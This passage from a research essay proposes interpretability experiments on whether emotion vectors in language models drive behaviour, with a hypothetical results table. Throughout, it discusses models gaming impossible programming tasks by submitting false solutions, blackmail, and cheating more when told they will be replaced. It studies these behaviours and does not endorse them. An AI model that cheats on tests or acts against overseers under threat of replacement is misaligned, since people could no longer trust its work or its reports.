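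where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how two quantities vary together, and Var is the variance. If *a* and *c* are both 1 and all three variances are equal, wording and behaviour have a correlation of 0.5. Researchers could then use activation patching to give *s* the same value in every run. Its variance would be zero, and the correlation should disappear.

In practice *u* and *v* may not be independent, because a hard task could encourage both complaints and cheating without any emotional state. Patching *s* would then reduce the correlation without removing it. Researchers should also patch an unrelated direction to check whether that weakens the correlation too.

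Finding that a model's wording and behaviour have a common source would count against separate systems for the two. It would not show whether that source was the model's own state or its representation of a character's feelings, because a simulated character's anger would also affect what the character says and does.

### Identical text with different activations

A language model's weights and the text so far determine its activations, apart from tiny rounding differences, so two identical copies can't process the same text in different internal states the way two people can read the same letter in different moods. Researchers have to intervene to create different states on identical text.

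Researchers could write one of the assistant's answers in advance, add an emotion vector while the model processes it, then remove the vector and offer the model a choice. The visible text would be the same with and without the vector, so it could not explain a difference in the choice. Ferrara's text-only control served this purpose for self-report, and a similar experiment could measure cheating or blackmail instead.

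Surface mimicry predicts no difference, while the other accounts allow one. Defenders of surface mimicry might reply that the vector acts like invisible words because it makes emotional words more likely. Researchers could test this by adding emotional words to the text. If the vector increased cheating much more than the visible words did, the reply would be less convincing.

Finding no difference would be harder to interpret, because the vector might have been too weak or the later choice might not have depended on the earlier answer. The experiment would therefore need a positive control, such as an earlier message about an alarming deadline, to show that earlier events can affect the choice.

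### Does the effect outlast a change of topic?

A persistent emotional state should last through an unrelated topic. Suppose a model receives bad news, explains how a pulley works and then gets a chance to cheat. If the state persists, the emotion readings should stay high during the explanation, and the model should cheat more afterwards. If the state is momentary, the readings should return to normal during the explanation, though the model might still cheat more if the new task led it to look back at the bad news.

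A lasting change in behaviour would not rule out character simulation. A bereaved person is still bereaved after doing an unrelated task, so an accurate simulation of that person would also continue to show grief.

Researchers could learn more by testing how the effect reaches the later task. The model might attend directly to the text where the emotion arose, or the words in between might carry the emotional information forward. Researchers could distinguish these routes by blocking attention from the later task to the original text. If the effect disappeared, the model had been relying on direct attention to that text. If the effect remained, the intervening words had carried it, as one would expect from a persistent state. Those words might instead carry a simple record that the assistant is upset, so researchers would also need to check whether emotion readings stayed high throughout.

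Kalfus (2026), in *Kimi's Room (Preliminary Results)*, used part of this approach to study self-report. He first tried to convince two models, Qwen3-32B and Kimi K2.6, that language models cannot feel emotion. He gave each model a 975-word argument and kept its reply, which agreed with the argument, in the conversation. He also fine-tuned Qwen on 1,200 answers it had written with the argument in view, leaving the argument out of the training text. As a control, he trained another copy the same way with an argument that it could not count letters.

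The model then received an unrelated question, such as how a doorknob latch works. While it processed a fixed, pre-written answer, Kalfus added an emotion vector, a control vector or nothing. He then asked whether it had felt anything, without adding the vector during this final question, since that might simply have made emotional words more likely. He built the vectors with a version of Anthropic's method and checked them on Keeman's collection of emotional scenes.

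Kalfus suggests that the experiment may show internal effects of emotional introspection, and stresses that it is not evidence for or against consciousness. The fixed answer is a strength because the visible text cannot reveal which vector he added. But the steered answer comes just before the question about feelings, so the model can attend directly to it. Even a reliable report would not show that a state had persisted through an unrelated topic. The experiment also measures self-report, not behaviour.

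The argument against feelings makes the test harder for the surface mimicry account, which predicts that a model that has just denied having emotions will keep denying them. Character simulation can explain a reversal more easily, because fiction contains many robots that believe they have no feelings and then discover some, and a model could follow that plot. A simulator would find it harder to name the right emotion without some access to the injected vector, but a simulated character can have that access as easily as a model reporting its own state.

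Shiller's *LLM Introspection* (2026) repeated earlier experiments on injected concepts with a wide range of models and tested explanations that did not involve introspection. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors can account for much of the apparent self-knowledge. The most plausible candidates for real introspection are models that only their developers can examine, and he thinks it is up to researchers with that access to show that those models are different.

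### Whose emotion affects the choice?

An emotion that belongs to the assistant should affect the assistant's choices more than one that belongs to somebody in a quotation. Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude's reply to "Hi, Claude" with vectors for either the current speaker's emotions or the other speaker's. The current speaker's vectors usually made Claude express the emotion, while the other speaker's often made it respond to someone else's emotion. For example, Claude apologised when steered with the other speaker's anger and wrote "You're safe" when steered with their fear.

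This is difficult to explain if an emotion vector only makes emotional words more likely. Character simulation also seems to explain one reply better than a state of the assistant's own does. When Claude was steered towards the current speaker's desperation, it wrote that it had to get to its sick son's school. Claude has no son, so the vector seems to have produced a desperate human character. A defender of the internal-state account could answer that the desperation was Claude's and that Claude had only learned human reasons for it. Several of the steered replies were barely coherent, so a single sentence is weak evidence either way.

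A test without steering could compare two prompts of the same length. In one, the assistant reads about a desperate character before starting an impossible programming task. In the other, it is told that it will be replaced if it fails the task. If only the threat to the assistant increased cheating, emotional words in the context could not fully explain the result. But a model that simulates characters well also tracks who feels what, so character simulation and both internal-state accounts could explain it.

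Changing the role the model plays might help distinguish the two accounts. Researchers could give the assistant a reason to be desperate, then ask it to write a story about a calm accountant who has a chance to cheat. A general state of the model might affect the accountant's choices, while an emotion that belonged only to the assistant character should not. Finding an effect would not be conclusive, because the assistant's earlier situation could simply suggest a story about pressure. Finding no effect would also fit a momentary state that the model activates only for the character who is currently acting.

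### Behaviour with no model in human text

Both mimicry accounts rely on patterns in human writing, so evidence that an emotion vector caused consistent behaviour people had never described would count against them. Such behaviour is hard to identify. For example, Claude's desperation vector responded to its shrinking token budget, and no human has a token budget. But people often write about running out of time or money, and a model could extend what it learned from that writing to tokens.

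Researchers could measure what a simulator would do by asking unsteered copies of the model to predict how a desperate assistant would act in an unfamiliar situation, such as choosing which saved notes to delete to free up memory. If the steered model consistently made a choice that the copies failed to predict, simulation would be a less likely explanation. Researchers would also need to check that steering with random directions that disrupt the model equally doesn't produce the same choice, since a damaged model can also behave unpredictably.

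To apply Goldenberg and Gross's standard, researchers could also measure a model's attention by the share that goes to threatening words while it reads, its decision speed by the number of words of reasoning it writes before choosing, and its motivation by the number of attempts it makes as the reward shrinks. An emotion would meet the standard only if it changed several of these together and for a sustained period.

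A model playing a character could imitate some of these effects. If a frightened model doesn't mention the colour of a door, it may be playing someone too scared to notice. Researchers could use a probe to check whether the model's activations still encode the colour. If they do, fear may have changed only the answer. If the model paid little attention to the colour while reading and the probe cannot detect it, fear changed how the model processed the text. That would be better evidence for an emotion as Goldenberg and Gross define it, although a very thorough simulation might change the processing in the same way.

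### A worked experiment

An experiment on wording and behaviour could use impossible programming tasks like the ones Claude received, with a short progress note after each failed attempt. The notes give the model a natural place to express emotion. The experiment has two measures:

- Cheating is the percentage of runs in which the model submits a false solution, which the researchers detect with hidden tests.
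- Emotional wording is a score from 0 to 10 for the progress notes, from raters who do not know which intervention the model received.

The two interventions are the desperation vector and the desperation deflection vector. The researchers use each at strengths of 0, 0.025 and 0.05, in every combination. This gives nine conditions, and 200 runs of each would make 1,800 runs. For cheating rates near 50%, the difference between two conditions would have a standard error of

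√(0.5 × 0.5 / 200 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 200) = 0.05

or five percentage points, so the experiment could usually detect differences of about 15 points. The researchers would also need random directions matched for disruption, and a pilot study to check that unsteered notes contain enough emotion for the score to fall as well as rise.

Suppose that desperation affects both measures and deflection affects only the wording. Four of the nine conditions might then look like this:

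| Desperation dose | Deflection dose | Cheating | Emotional wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30% | 3 |
| 0.025 | 0 | 55% | 5 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 80% | 7 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 80% | 2 |

In the first three rows, cheating and emotional wording rise together. The last row has more cheating than the second row but less emotional wording. Together, the four results form a reversed association, which rules out explaining them by any single variable with monotonic effects.

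These results would rule out surface mimicry, which predicts that cheating will fall when the desperate wording disappears, but they would not separate the other three accounts. To do that, the researchers would run a second stage in which they add the desperation vector, at the same doses, only while the model processes a fixed answer about pulleys. The model would then process two more fixed answers, on neutral topics and without steering, before starting the programming task. In some runs, the researchers would also stop the model from attending to the steered answer after the first neutral answer had begun to carry any state forward.

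| Account | Deflection added during the task | Desperation added only during the earlier answer | The same, with attention to that answer blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface mimicry | Wording and cheating both fall | No effect on either measure | No effect on either measure |
| Character simulation | Only wording falls | Both may rise, if the model treats the desperation as the assistant's | No firm prediction |
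| Momentary state | Only wording falls | Both rise only if the model looks back at the steered answer | No effect on either measure |
| Persistent state | Only wording falls | Both rise with the dose | Both still rise |

If cheating and emotional wording still rose with attention blocked, and emotion readings stayed high through the neutral answers, a persistent state would be the best internal-state explanation. If both increases disappeared with attention blocked, a momentary state would fit better. Character simulation could explain either result, depending on how the model tracks its characters.

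Character simulation is hardest to distinguish from a momentary state when the state is the representation a model uses for whichever character is speaking. Both accounts then predict the same activations at the same moments, with the same effects on wording and behaviour. They differ only on whether the emotion belongs to the model or to a character it is playing, and none of the results in the table would show which is right.

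Researchers could test the disagreement if they found an emotion representation that the model used only for the assistant. They could ablate it and measure both the assistant's choices and how convincingly the model writes desperate fictional characters. If the assistant's choices changed but the characters stayed equally convincing, a general ability to simulate emotional characters could not fully explain the assistant's behaviour.
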